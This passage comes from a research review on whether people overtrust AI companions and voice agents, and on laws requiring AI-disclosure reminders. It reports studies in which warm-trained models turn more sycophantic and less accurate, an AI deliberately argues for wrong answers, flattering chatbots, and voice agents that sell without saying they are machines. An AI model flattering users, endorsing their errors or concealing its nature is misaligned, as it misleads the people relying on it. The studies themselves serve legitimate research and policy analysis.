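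Nobody can draw up a table like this for comfort. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that reliance on advice becomes overreliance when the user accepts wrong advice. Comfort has no wrong answer to accept, and a limit based on quantity would mean deciding how much is too much. They look instead for signs that a person's reliance has become compulsive, shuts out other people or reduces her autonomy. Ruth may rely heavily on her app for comfort and still judge its advice well, or she may never seek comfort from it and believe everything it tells her about medicine.

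### Does seeing a mind in it make people take its advice?

Closeness could make people too trusting if they come to see a mind in the chatbot and take its word as they would a friend's. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) looked for a link between seeing a mind in ChatGPT and trusting its advice in 410 American adults. Participants rated how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable of 20 other mental states. In a separate task, they answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people, then saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer and could change their own. The answers actually came from earlier participants, who had been right about 62% of the time.

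When ChatGPT's advice contradicted them, people switched to it 58% of the time. Those who saw ChatGPT as more conscious switched slightly less often, if anything (a correlation of −0.10), and the data were about fifty times more likely if there was no link than if there was a positive one. People who credited ChatGPT with intelligence, such as the ability to reason and remember, took much more of its advice, while those who credited it with feelings, such as hope or guilt, took slightly less.

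People who saw ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow it more often. This is a reason for caution about self-reported reliance, including the ratings in the four-week UK trial. People who often used social apps such as Replika also saw ChatGPT as more conscious, but they took less of its advice.

A bare answer about the population of Colombia is very different from Ruth's evening conversations with her app. Colombatto and colleagues acknowledge that a capacity for emotion may matter more when the advice is about relationships or mental health. If Ruth thinks that her app understands hurt feelings, she has some reason to take its advice about her sister. The study also measured people's existing beliefs about ChatGPT without trying to change them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) found that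 people attribute different mental capacities to a language model when it is presented as a companion, so researchers could vary the presentation at random and count how much right and wrong advice people accept.

### Warm models and wrong answers

Calibration can also get worse because the machine's answers become less reliable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had a language model rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then tested the warm models and the originals on questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

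The warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness, the difference grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness did not change it significantly. Warm models were also 11 percentage points more likely to agree with a user who suggested a wrong answer.

Ruth is most likely to ask about her drinking when she is sad. Suppose that her app then gives 68 right answers in 100 instead of 80, and that she accepts the same proportions of right and wrong answers as she did in the spring. She would accept 24 wrong answers instead of 15, even though her judgement had not changed. Reminding her that she was talking to a machine would not make the answers more accurate.

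Researchers dispute whether warmth causes these errors. Any further training can damage a model's existing abilities, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models did about as well as they had before the training, or better. But Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, used a different control, training models on the original replies with no change of tone. On a test of common misconceptions, a small Llama model's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% whether the replies were warm or unchanged. They conclude that warmth "is not the root cause" and blame the mismatch between training on long chats and testing on single questions.

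That conclusion goes further than their results. They trained on nearly ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, which gave the training more opportunity to do general damage. They also found that instructing GPT-4o-mini to be warm, with no training, cut its trivia score from 73.2% to 62.0%, though the same instruction improved the Llama model's arithmetic. General damage from training may well account for some of Ibrahim and colleagues' 7.43 points, but it doesn't obviously explain why sadness made the warm models' disadvantage larger.

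The effect also depends on the model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 models with agreeable and disagreeable personas. Agreeableness made some models much more sycophantic, including the Llama model used in both studies above, but it had no effect on others or made them less sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues' five models all date from 2024, so their percentages are a poor guide to a current companion app's errors.

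### Weeks and months of use

Several studies suggest that people rely on AI more for comfort as they use it. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. At the start and the end, researchers asked participants whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned to personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%, while neither changed much among those assigned to impersonal topics.

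The erosion argument predicts a difference like this between personal and impersonal conversation. But only people who discussed personal problems with ChatGPT could learn how well it handled them. If it helped more than they had expected, they were right to think better of it, and their calibration may have improved. The trial could not show whether it did, because it measured whom people would rather talk to, which has no correct answer.

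Nguyen and colleagues found at least one sign of overreliance in 63.2% of 114 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. They saw harm, such as damage to a user's other relationships, in 10.5% of the conversations. These figures don't establish that overreliance grows with time. In the wider collection, half of the chat histories with usable dates covered about two and a half hours or less. The researchers also describe some users showing less confidence in their own judgement, which is relevant to how people treat a machine's advice.

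Teenagers' accounts are more dramatic. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably relevant to teenagers. Posters described losing sleep over an AI companion, neglecting schoolwork or preferring it to their friends, and those who knew it was artificial still felt guilt, obligation and grief. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so their sample can't show how common these experiences are. The study also didn't test whether teenagers believed bad advice.

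Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested how well 67 people could tell real news from fake in three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, people judged news items, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items alone. The chatbot's help raised their accuracy by about 21 points. But their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

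Some of that decline was probably temporary. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had talked to the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which was not statistically significant. The study also had no comparison group that judged news for a month without a chatbot, so boredom could explain part of the result. The researchers had removed every item the chatbot got wrong, so participants never had bad advice to reject, and the study covers only the first row of Ruth's table.

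### When the advice is wrong

To fill in the second row, researchers have to give people wrong advice on purpose. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an advisor. The advisor was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the third experiment, the last conversation was about a question the participant had answered correctly with great confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many people it persuaded.

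| The AI's record in the first four conversations | Participants learned the correct answer each time | Participants never learned the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People adjusted their trust to the AI's record when they learned the correct answers. Without those answers, they were not significantly warier of an AI that had misled them four times than of one that had been right four times (48% versus 38%). In an earlier experiment without feedback, people's reliance started high and didn't change systematically from the first conversation to the fifth.

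How well people told good advice from bad depended on what they already knew. Across the four experiments, in conversations where the AI's record could not reveal the answer, the AI persuaded people who disagreed with it 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. The gap was about 17 points for people who had been 90% sure of their own answer and close to zero for people who had been 50% sure. Ruth may be 90% sure how her sister would take a letter, but she probably knows much less about stopping drinking, where a mistake would be more dangerous.

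Ruth also gets little feedback. If her sister never replies to the letter the app helped her write, Ruth can't tell whether the letter was wrong or her sister wasn't ready. As Jones and colleagues note, some interpersonal questions never get a decisive answer. Ruth could therefore misjudge the app's advice for years, even if she always remembered that it came from a machine.

### Is lower awareness the cause?

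Nothing in these studies shows that people judge advice worse because they have stopped thinking about the fact that it comes from a machine. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people often accepted wrong advice in the first conversation, before a bond could have formed. Conversations in the first experiment averaged little more than a minute. In the fourth, 94% of the people who had talked to an AI identified it as one afterwards. They may not have been thinking about this while they argued about physics, but a long emotional conversation can't have been the reason, because they hadn't had one.

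A good track record could explain how Ruth changed between spring and autumn, even if she never lost awareness that the app is a machine. If it has been right about her boiler, her tax form and her sore knee, she has some reason to stop checking, and will then miss the one answer that is wrong. Jones and colleagues' evidence for this is mixed. The gap between 67% and 21% in their third experiment is between an AI that had always been right and one that had always been wrong, so it could come entirely from people losing trust in the second. In the fourth experiment, where people also learned the correct answers, an AI that had been right four times persuaded over 90% of those who disagreed with it in the last conversation, compared with 83% in first conversations. That rise was not significant, but the AI had argued for the truth more often in the first conversations. A comparison that allowed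 for this, which the researchers had not planned in advance, found a rise from 74% to 90%.

Flattery may also worsen people's judgement of an AI's advice. In the study by Jones and colleagues, people were more likely to end up agreeing with the AI when it flattered them in its first message, but flattery was not assigned at random. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks, or to use none. Most people still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the flattering AI than with the neutral one. Feeling understood explained more than half of the difference, while greater certainty did not explain it. The experiment did not test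 whether flattery made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

Convenience may also affect reliance. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which people relied on a system more when its work was harder to check. At eleven at night, Ruth can follow the app's advice at once, but she would have to wait until morning to ask a doctor. None of the experiments above varied how hard it was to check an answer.

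The explanation most at odds with the erosion argument is that people trust a machine because it is a machine. Ruth may think a computer's advice is more objective than a friend's, because a computer has no quarrel with her sister and doesn't get tired. If so, forgetting that it was a machine would make her trust it less. Jones and colleagues cite earlier work on both *algorithm aversion*, in which people trust computers less than they should, and *algorithm appreciation*, in which they trust them too much.

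Their fourth experiment offers a partial test, because the researchers called every advisor "an advisor", whether it was GPT-5 or another participant. People ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with the human in 65%. This doesn't show that they were deferring to a machine, since the AI wrote messages about four times as long and used far more mathematics. The people with a human advisor provide more informative evidence, because they could not tell what they were talking to and 53% guessed that it was an AI. Those who guessed "AI" accepted the advice on the last question at nearly the same rate as those who guessed "human" (the four-point difference was not significant). With only 123 people, who guessed after the conversations, this comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

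To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give people a mix of right and wrong advice during weeks of personal conversation. Just before each piece of advice, they would remind a random half of the people that it comes from a machine. If fading awareness is the problem, the reminder should make people reject wrong advice more often, without an equal rise in how often they reject right advice. If people think machines are objective, the reminder should make them accept more of both. If they have stopped checking because the app is usually right, or because checking is a nuisance, the reminder should make little difference.

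## Voice agents

Most of the experiments described so far used typed messages. Suppose Ruth switches her companion app to voice calls. She starts the calls herself, so she still knows that the voice is software. Her mother, meanwhile, gets a call from what sounds like a friendly woman asking about her heating bills. If the caller is a voice agent and doesn't say so, Ruth's mother may hang up twenty minutes later without ever finding out. In that case, she didn't lose track of the fact that she was talking to a machine during the conversation, because she never knew it.

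### What a voice adds to the words

People judge what a speaker feels partly from pace, pitch, breaths, pauses and laughter. Timing alone can affect that judgment. If Ruth says aloud that she once drove home drunk and hears two seconds of silence, she may take it for disapproval, though she would think nothing of waiting two seconds for a reply to a typed message.

These cues also affect whether people think there is a person behind the words. *Is voice really persuasive?* (Ischen, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments by Schroeder and Epley (2016) in which people were more likely to think a human had written a script if they heard it than if they read it. The effect disappeared when the speech lacked natural variation in pace and intonation. But these people had to guess who had written the script, whereas Ruth knows she is talking to an app because she installed it herself, and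 a natural laugh isn't evidence that it is a person.

Speech could still make it easier for Ruth to stop thinking about the fact that she is talking to a machine. A chat window can display an AI label throughout a conversation, but a spoken notice lasts only a few seconds. Her phone may show the app's name, but it is face down beside the sink. She also can't scroll back through a call and notice that the voice has used the same comforting phrase four times.

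On the other hand, a voice can go wrong in ways that text can't. It may mispronounce her sister's name, start talking before she has finished, or answer bad news in a cheerful tone. Even a convincing breath might seem odd if she thought about it, because software doesn't breathe.

### Can people hear the difference?

Ruth's mother can judge only by what she hears. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) used an online game to test how well people can tell synthetic speech from real speech. The 1,768 players heard one clip at a time, which they could replay as often as they liked, and decided whether it was real or fake. About half the clips were real, and the rest came from 138 speech systems.

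Players correctly identified 71.2% of the fake clips and 64.1% of the real ones, where guessing would have scored 50%. They identified only 61.3% of the voices from commercial services, which a company might well use on its telephone line. Practice helped a little. The game revealed the answer after every clip, and accuracy rose from 67% in a player's first five rounds to 71% among people who had played more than 15.

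In a 2021 version of the game, players correctly identified about 73% of both kinds of clip. Players have therefore become worse mainly at recognising real speech, which Müller and Choong interpret as growing distrust of genuine recordings. But the newer game used newer collections of recordings, so some of the change may come from the clips.

A suspicion based on this kind of listening is weak evidence that a caller is a machine. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 calls come from commercial voice agents, and that people judge callers as accurately as these players judged clips.

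| | Listener suspects a machine | Listener doesn't suspect a machine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 calls from voice agents | 61 | 39 |
| 900 calls from people | 323 | 577 |

The listener would suspect a machine in 384 calls and be right in only 61 of them, or 16%. Real listeners would probably suspect far fewer callers, because nobody has told them to expect machines. They would wrongly accuse fewer people but miss more machines.

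*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a study by Barrington and colleagues (2025) of voice clones, which are synthetic copies of a particular person's voice. Listeners thought the clone and the original were the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and, on average, did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. They listened for hesitations, pauses, changes of tone and expressiveness. Speech systems can now imitate all of these, and people often mistook AI and human voices for each other. The below-chance score suggests that the cues misled people rather than merely failing to help. Perhaps the people who recorded the scam scripts sounded wooden, while the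 AI speech included realistic hesitations.

All these listeners heard recordings. In a live call, Ruth's mother could interrupt or ask an odd question, and a slow or irrelevant answer might give the agent away. But the listeners in the experiments were trying to catch a fake, while she is thinking about her heating. Her age may matter too. In the 2021 game, older players did worse. The 2026 game showed no meaningful trend with age, but it only compared age groups up to 49.

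### Telling people on the telephone

If people on the phone can't hear that they are talking to a machine, telling them should make much more difference than it does in a chat window. A field experiment by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), *Machines vs. Humans*, supports this. A Chinese financial company phoned more than 6,200 customers with a sales offer, and each customer was randomly assigned to a voice agent or a human caller. The agent sold as much as proficient human workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones when it didn't reveal what it was, but purchases fell by about 80% when it said at the start that it was a machine. Customers who knew were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

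The AI label made practically no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's typed experiment, but almost everyone there already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Many of the telephone customers would have taken the caller for a person if they hadn't been told. The two experiments also measured different behaviour. A customer who hears that a machine is calling can hang up without considering the offer, while the paid participants in the typed experiment read the arguments.

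The sales experiment is better evidence than any laboratory study that knowing they are talking to a machine can restrain people. The experiment is old, though, and customers with more AI experience reacted less strongly to the disclosure. The effect was also weaker when the disclosure came later, perhaps because people had already judged the agent by how it handled the conversation.

In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. A recruitment firm randomly assigned them to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The applicants knew when the interviewer was an AI, and about 5% of those interviewed by the AI ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to it. Of those who could choose, 78% chose the AI.

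Applicants interviewed by the AI gave more information relevant to hiring than those interviewed by humans, and they were 12% more likely to receive a job offer. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally. So people will talk freely to a voice they know is artificial, though these applicants were describing their work experience and, unlike people who receive a sales call, would have lost the chance of a job by hanging up.

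People who ask for a machine may also react differently from people who are given one without asking. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested this with typed conversations. They asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather tell a human stranger or an AI about it. They then randomly assigned each person to one of the two, and everyone knew which it was before they started. The analysis covered 944 people, who each chatted for five minutes.

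People who chose the AI and got it felt more empathy from it than others felt from human partners, but people who wanted a human and got the AI did not. A language model rated the AI's messages as equally empathetic in both cases, so the difference seems to come from the people rather than the messages. If the same is true on the telephone, Ruth may find her companion's voice comforting, while her mother would find the same voice on a helpline no better than a human stranger's.

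Both groups became more willing to use the AI after trying it. Overall, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said immediately afterwards that they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

### Four weeks of typing or talking to ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the largest trial to compare typing with talking over several weeks. This is the 28-day ChatGPT trial that produced the earlier result about preferring AI for personal matters. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*).

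The study randomly assigned people a way of talking to ChatGPT and a type of topic. One group typed, another used a voice with a more engaging personality than ChatGPT's usual one, and a third used a voice that was more professional and emotionally distant than usual. Within each group, some people received a personal topic every day, some received an impersonal one, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, gives an average of 109 people for each of the nine combinations.

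The researchers measured four outcomes:

- loneliness
- how much people socialised with other people
- emotional dependence on the AI
- problematic use of it

Fang and colleagues detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of these. Neither talking instead of typing nor hearing an engaging voice instead of a neutral one made a detectable difference. Both the people and the AI behaved differently from one condition to another, so similarity between the conditions doesn't explain this result. For example, Shi and colleagues classified 43.1% of conversations in the personal condition as emotional support, compared with 9.6% in the open-ended one.

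The first version of Fang and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reported different results, which newspapers covered widely in the spring of 2025. It reported that people were less lonely on average after the month, especially if they had used the engaging voice, and that the advantages of voice over text shrank among people who used the chatbot a lot. Newspapers also covered a warning that extended daily use could reduce socialising.

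The current version no longer supports a claim that voice helps or harms. The average fall in loneliness was never strong evidence either, because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, and people might have felt less lonely by the end of the month without one.

Voice may still have an effect, even though the trial found no significant one. With about 330 people using each mode, a simple comparison of two modes would usually detect a difference of a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, which is slightly smaller than the effect of the AI label on closeness in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment. The trial could easily have missed a weaker effect. It also had no group that used voice with ChatGPT's usual personality, so it couldn't separate the effect of speech from that of personality.

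The researchers analysed 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, because many dropped out or didn't follow the instructions. They removed 29 people for typing when they should have been talking. About 70% of the final group had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, so the trial mostly included people who had not been drawn to it.

### What the link with heavy use can show

Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes in every condition. People who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive also tended to depend on it more. OpenAI's companion paper reports a similar link among heavy users of voice mode, whom the researchers followed for three months outside the trial.

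People were not randomly assigned an amount of time to talk, so these links can't establish that heavy use does harm. A lonely person has more reason to talk to a chatbot and more free time to do it. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start, as the researchers did in the first version, doesn't solve the problem, because it can't account for later events. If somebody's marriage breaks down in the second week, for example, they may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more as a result.

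"Heavy" use here is also relative to an average of 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot. The most active participant averaged less than 28 minutes a day, which is less than half of Ruth's hour a night.

The trial is weak evidence against the erosion argument. All the participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT. If an engaging voice made people stop thinking about that, and if thinking about it had limited their dependence, those who used the voice should have become more dependent than those who typed. The researchers detected no such difference. But they didn't test whether people kept in mind that they were talking to a machine, and five minutes may be too short for anyone to stop thinking about it.

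### Listening takes effort

A voice might also make people worse at noticing that someone is trying to influence them. Ischen and colleagues had two reasons to suspect this. A voice might make the agent seem more human, so that people would assume its motive was friendly rather than commercial. Following speech might also take more effort than reading, leaving people less attention for spotting a sales pitch, as with Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers.

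One experiment randomly assigned 450 people to a virtual assistant that recommended products by text, by voice, or by voice with an on-screen transcript. People rated the text assistant as more human-like than the voice assistant, with or without the transcript. The more human-like they found the assistant, the better they thought of the brand and the more willing they were to buy. Voice took more effort to process, and that effort was linked to more persuasion knowledge.

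This looks like the opposite of what Campbell and Kirmani found, perhaps because their customers were working on a separate task that distracted them from the salesperson. Listeners who strain to follow an assistant are concentrating on the assistant, so they may be more likely to notice when it names a brand.

If that is the reason, the protection may not last. The experiment appeared in 2022, before chatbots could hold fluent spoken conversations, and an assistant that was tiring to follow may also have sounded mechanical. A current voice agent that is easy to understand would take less effort to follow and could seem more human than text does. Ruth would also be focused on her sister rather than on the voice.

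Other evidence conflicts. Ischen and colleagues cite a study by Cho and colleagues (2019) in which people found a voice assistant more human-like than a text one and liked it better for practical tasks. In *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, Voorveld and Araujo asked 180 people to respond to scenarios. Recommendations in text on a screen were the most persuasive, while those from a smart speaker made people the most worried about security. A speaker that listens in the kitchen may remind people of the company behind it more than a chat window does, though people imagining a scenario have more time to think about this than people in a conversation.

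Teaching people about voice assistants can also make them more alert. Markus, Baumann and Pfister (2025), in *The impact of persuasion literacy training on anthropomorphization, privacy, and self-determined interactions*, tested two online courses for students who already knew that voice assistants were machines. The courses explained why the assistants seem human and how their humanlike features can influence users. Afterwards, students were better at recognising attempts at persuasion and saw the assistants as less human-like. The study doesn't show whether they would remember what they learned during an emotional conversation.

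### Whether voice differs in kind or in degree

The erosion argument starts from someone who knows that the other party is a machine, but Ruth's mother may never know it. She can't reliably tell from the sound, and the sales experiment suggests that she would behave very differently if the agent told her.

The evidence suggests that voice makes at most a difference of degree for Ruth. A voice gives her more cues that somebody is there and takes the label out of view, but it doesn't change what she would say if asked whether she was talking to a machine. It may make that fact easier to forget during a call. However, the four-week trial found no sign that talking made people more dependent than typing did, and in Ischen and colleagues' experiment voice made people slightly more alert.

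None of these studies examined a long emotional call. Müller and Choong's players judged isolated clips, Jabarian and Henkel's applicants talked about work, and people in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged about five minutes a day. These experiments would not have shown whether an hour of talking to a voice that breathes and laughs affects people differently from an hour of typing.

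## What reminders and the model's own conduct can do

One sentence at the start of the call would have told Ruth's mother that she was talking to a machine. Ruth already knows, but if she lives in New York, her companion app still has to tell her every evening she uses it. Legislators in several countries now require notices like this, and some have begun to regulate what a chatbot may say about itself.

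Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, explained the theory behind reminders in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025). He said that users know they are talking to an AI, but "you start to treat it like it is a human". In his account, a reminder interrupts this before feelings and attachment develop. This assumes that people still know they are talking to a machine but stop thinking about it during the conversation, that a reminder brings it back to mind, and that having it in mind slows attachment.

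How much a notice can do depends on what the person is missing. Ruth's mother doesn't know she is talking to a machine, and one clear sentence is enough to tell her. If Ruth knows but is absorbed in the quarrel with her sister, a notice could remind her for a moment, but she would need another once she was absorbed again. If she is already aware of it and carries on anyway, the notice tells her nothing new. She might get more from learning what the app has been instructed to achieve, since disclosures and warnings of that kind roughly halved chatbots' influence on political opinions.

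### What the law requires

*Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must do this at the beginning of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. They need not give the opening notice more than once a day. The rule doesn't define a continuing interaction, so it is unclear whether the three hours start again after a user takes a break.

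The rule may also miss most emotional use. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) exclude systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and the makers of general-purpose chatbots could argue that the exclusion covers their products. Yet in Kirk and colleagues' UK survey, people who used AI for company or support mostly used general-purpose chatbots. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report on possible legislation in Virginia, concludes that policy shouldn't distinguish AI companions from other chatbots that people use for companionship.

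California came close to the same rule. A California Assembly document describes a version of the state's bill, SB 243, that would have required reminders for every user at the start and every three hours. The enacted law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. Ruth chose her companion's name and face, so she would probably not get one. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI, and every three hours it must remind them and suggest a break.

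A second California law, signed in September 2026, replaces those rules for minors. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators that admit children to repeat the AI notice periodically during extended interactions, but it doesn't specify how often. It also sets default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day, which only a parent can change. These duties begin in July 2027, but the three-hour reminder may lapse when the law takes effect that January, which would leave a six-month gap.

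The European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 50*) requires companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people learn they are interacting with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) limits that exception to cases where there is almost no doubt. It expects that one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough, but thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for AI companions, children and people in emotional distress.

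The guidelines also cover calls like the one to Ruth's mother. A voice agent should say at the start that it is an AI, and a distinctive tone isn't enough. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for somebody, must also disclose whom it is acting for. Ruth's mother would then learn that the caller was software and that it was working for, say, a heating company. Knowing whom the caller works for is persuasion knowledge, and it might do more to make her careful than knowing the caller is software.

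Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* describes interim measures that five Chinese agencies published in April 2026. According to Just Security, providers must tell every user directly that they are talking to AI, and must remind users of all ages to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Providers must also have a mode for minors with time limits and "reality reminders", and may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative.

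| Rule | Who must receive a notice | How often | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | All users of AI companions | At the start, up to once a day, then at least every three hours | November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Adults who could be misled; all known minors | For minors, at least every three hours | January 2026 |
| California, Adam's Law | Children | Periodically in extended interactions | July 2027 |
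| EU, Article 50 | Everyone, unless it is obvious | By the first interaction; probably repeated for AI companions | August 2026 |
| China | All users | Told it is AI; break reminder after two hours' continuous use | July 2026 |

Ruth talks for an hour a night, so in New York she would see about 365 notices a year, all at the start of a conversation. She would never see New York's three-hour reminder or China's two-hour break reminder. Bores's theory depends on notices that arrive in the middle of a conversation, but only people who talk for hours without stopping receive those. These people are probably among the most absorbed users, and some have nobody else to talk to.

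### The case against reminders

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, published an opinion paper against mandatory reminders in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companions aren't human and become attached anyway. They argue that knowing this may even encourage people to confide in the chatbot, which brings them closer to it. They also argue that a reminder may distress people who are already isolated.

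Their claim that users already know is based on data, and the interviews and chat logs described earlier support it for adults who chose a companion app. But it doesn't rebut Bores's argument, because he agrees that users know. His theory is that they stop thinking about it during the conversation, and interviews can't establish whether they do.

Studies also support the claim that knowing you are talking to a machine doesn't prevent attachment. But most of these studies began with people who were already attached, so they left out anyone whom that knowledge had kept from becoming attached. Similarly, interviewing people who were injured while wearing a seat belt would show that belts don't prevent every injury, but not that they are useless. Kleinert and colleagues assigned the AI label at random and found that it slightly reduced closeness. But reminding people of something they have known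 for a year will probably do less than telling them the first time.

The argument about confiding is mostly inference. It requires that people confide because they know they are talking to a machine, that a reminder strengthens this effect, and that the extra confiding deepens attachment. There is good evidence that confiding brings people closer, but the evidence that people say more to a machine is mixed. The experiments also didn't test whether a reminder makes people confide more when they already know they are talking to a machine.

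These claims are also in some tension. If the notice tells Ruth only what she already had in mind, it is hard to see why she would confide more after reading it. If it does remind her that she is talking to a machine, it could restore some of her reserve as well as her sense of safety. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo could still be right that the net effect is harmful, but only an experiment can establish which effect is larger.

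Their concern about distress has a firmer basis. They cite research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't human. Researchers have observed this sadness, but the idea that a notice would provoke it is an inference, though a modest one. They also raise the possibility that a notice stressing that a companion is out of reach could make things worse for someone already at risk of suicide. They base this on individual deaths, not on any study of reminders.

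The effect of a reminder could depend heavily on its wording. In an interview in *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo says that New York's notice has to state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". But the enacted rule requires only a statement that the user isn't communicating with a human, which tells users little because nearly everyone on a companion app would accept it. The stronger wording would address something people disagree about, since many Replika users believe that AI is already sentient. It would also be much more painful for a lonely person to read.

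Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research on how to word reminders, when to send them and when to pause them, but they don't want to abolish them. Campos-Castillo says there is no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment with a constant AI label can't answer this question, because none of the participants had an existing bond with the AI.

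New York may have created a useful natural experiment. Since November 2025, companion apps should have shown their New York users a notice every day, while adults in many other states had no right to one. Researchers could compare the two groups before and after that date on how long people talked, how often they came back, and how often they expressed distress soon after a notice. They would need the companies' logs, and the comparison would fail if companies showed the notice everywhere. Researchers would also learn little about reminders in the middle of a conversation, because few people talk for three hours at a time.

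### Children, the confused and people nobody told

Laestadius limits her objection to people who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation, so it doesn't apply to Ruth's mother, who didn't know she was talking to one. In the Chinese sales experiment, an opening disclosure had a far larger effect than any label has had on people who already knew they were talking to a machine. A notice is most useful to someone who would otherwise think they were talking to a person, and it only has to appear once, provided they take it in.

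Some people may not understand that they are dealing with a machine, or may forget it. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a robotic pet that looks and behaves very like a real animal. A person with dementia might understand in the morning that the cat on her lap is a machine and believe in the afternoon that it is alive. She loses the knowledge, as the erosion argument says, but because of her illness rather than an emotional conversation. Repeating the notice would correct her belief each time, but it could also upset her, and a carer might reasonably decide that the cat does no harm.

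Children are the usual reason for requiring reminders, and they may need them more than adults do. But JCOTS finds limited scientific evidence about how minors use chatbots, and documented harm among both minors and adults. A young child might well think a character is lonely while the tablet is off. The New York notice wouldn't correct that mistake, because a child can believe something is lonely without believing it is human. The children who met Robovie, for example, thought a robot had feelings. The teenagers on Reddit who grieved over companions they knew were artificial seem to be in Ruth's position rather than her mother's.

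### The hundredth notice

People stop noticing things that appear repeatedly if they never have to act on them. The Commission's guidelines call this "banner blindness" and cite it as a reason not to show more notices than necessary. Ruth would see the same sentence every night when she opened the app, before she was absorbed in anything. By the spring she would probably be dismissing it automatically.

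Asking users whether they remember the notice wouldn't show that they had thought about it. Some people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment remembered an AI label they had never seen, perhaps because they expected one and assumed out of habit that it had been there.

A notice would hold Ruth's attention longer if its wording changed, or if it appeared at irregular moments and referred to what she was doing. But it would also be more likely to interrupt her while she was crying, when Laestadius and Campos-Castillo most fear its effect. Designers can't easily avoid this trade-off, because whatever makes a notice hard to ignore also makes it more intrusive.

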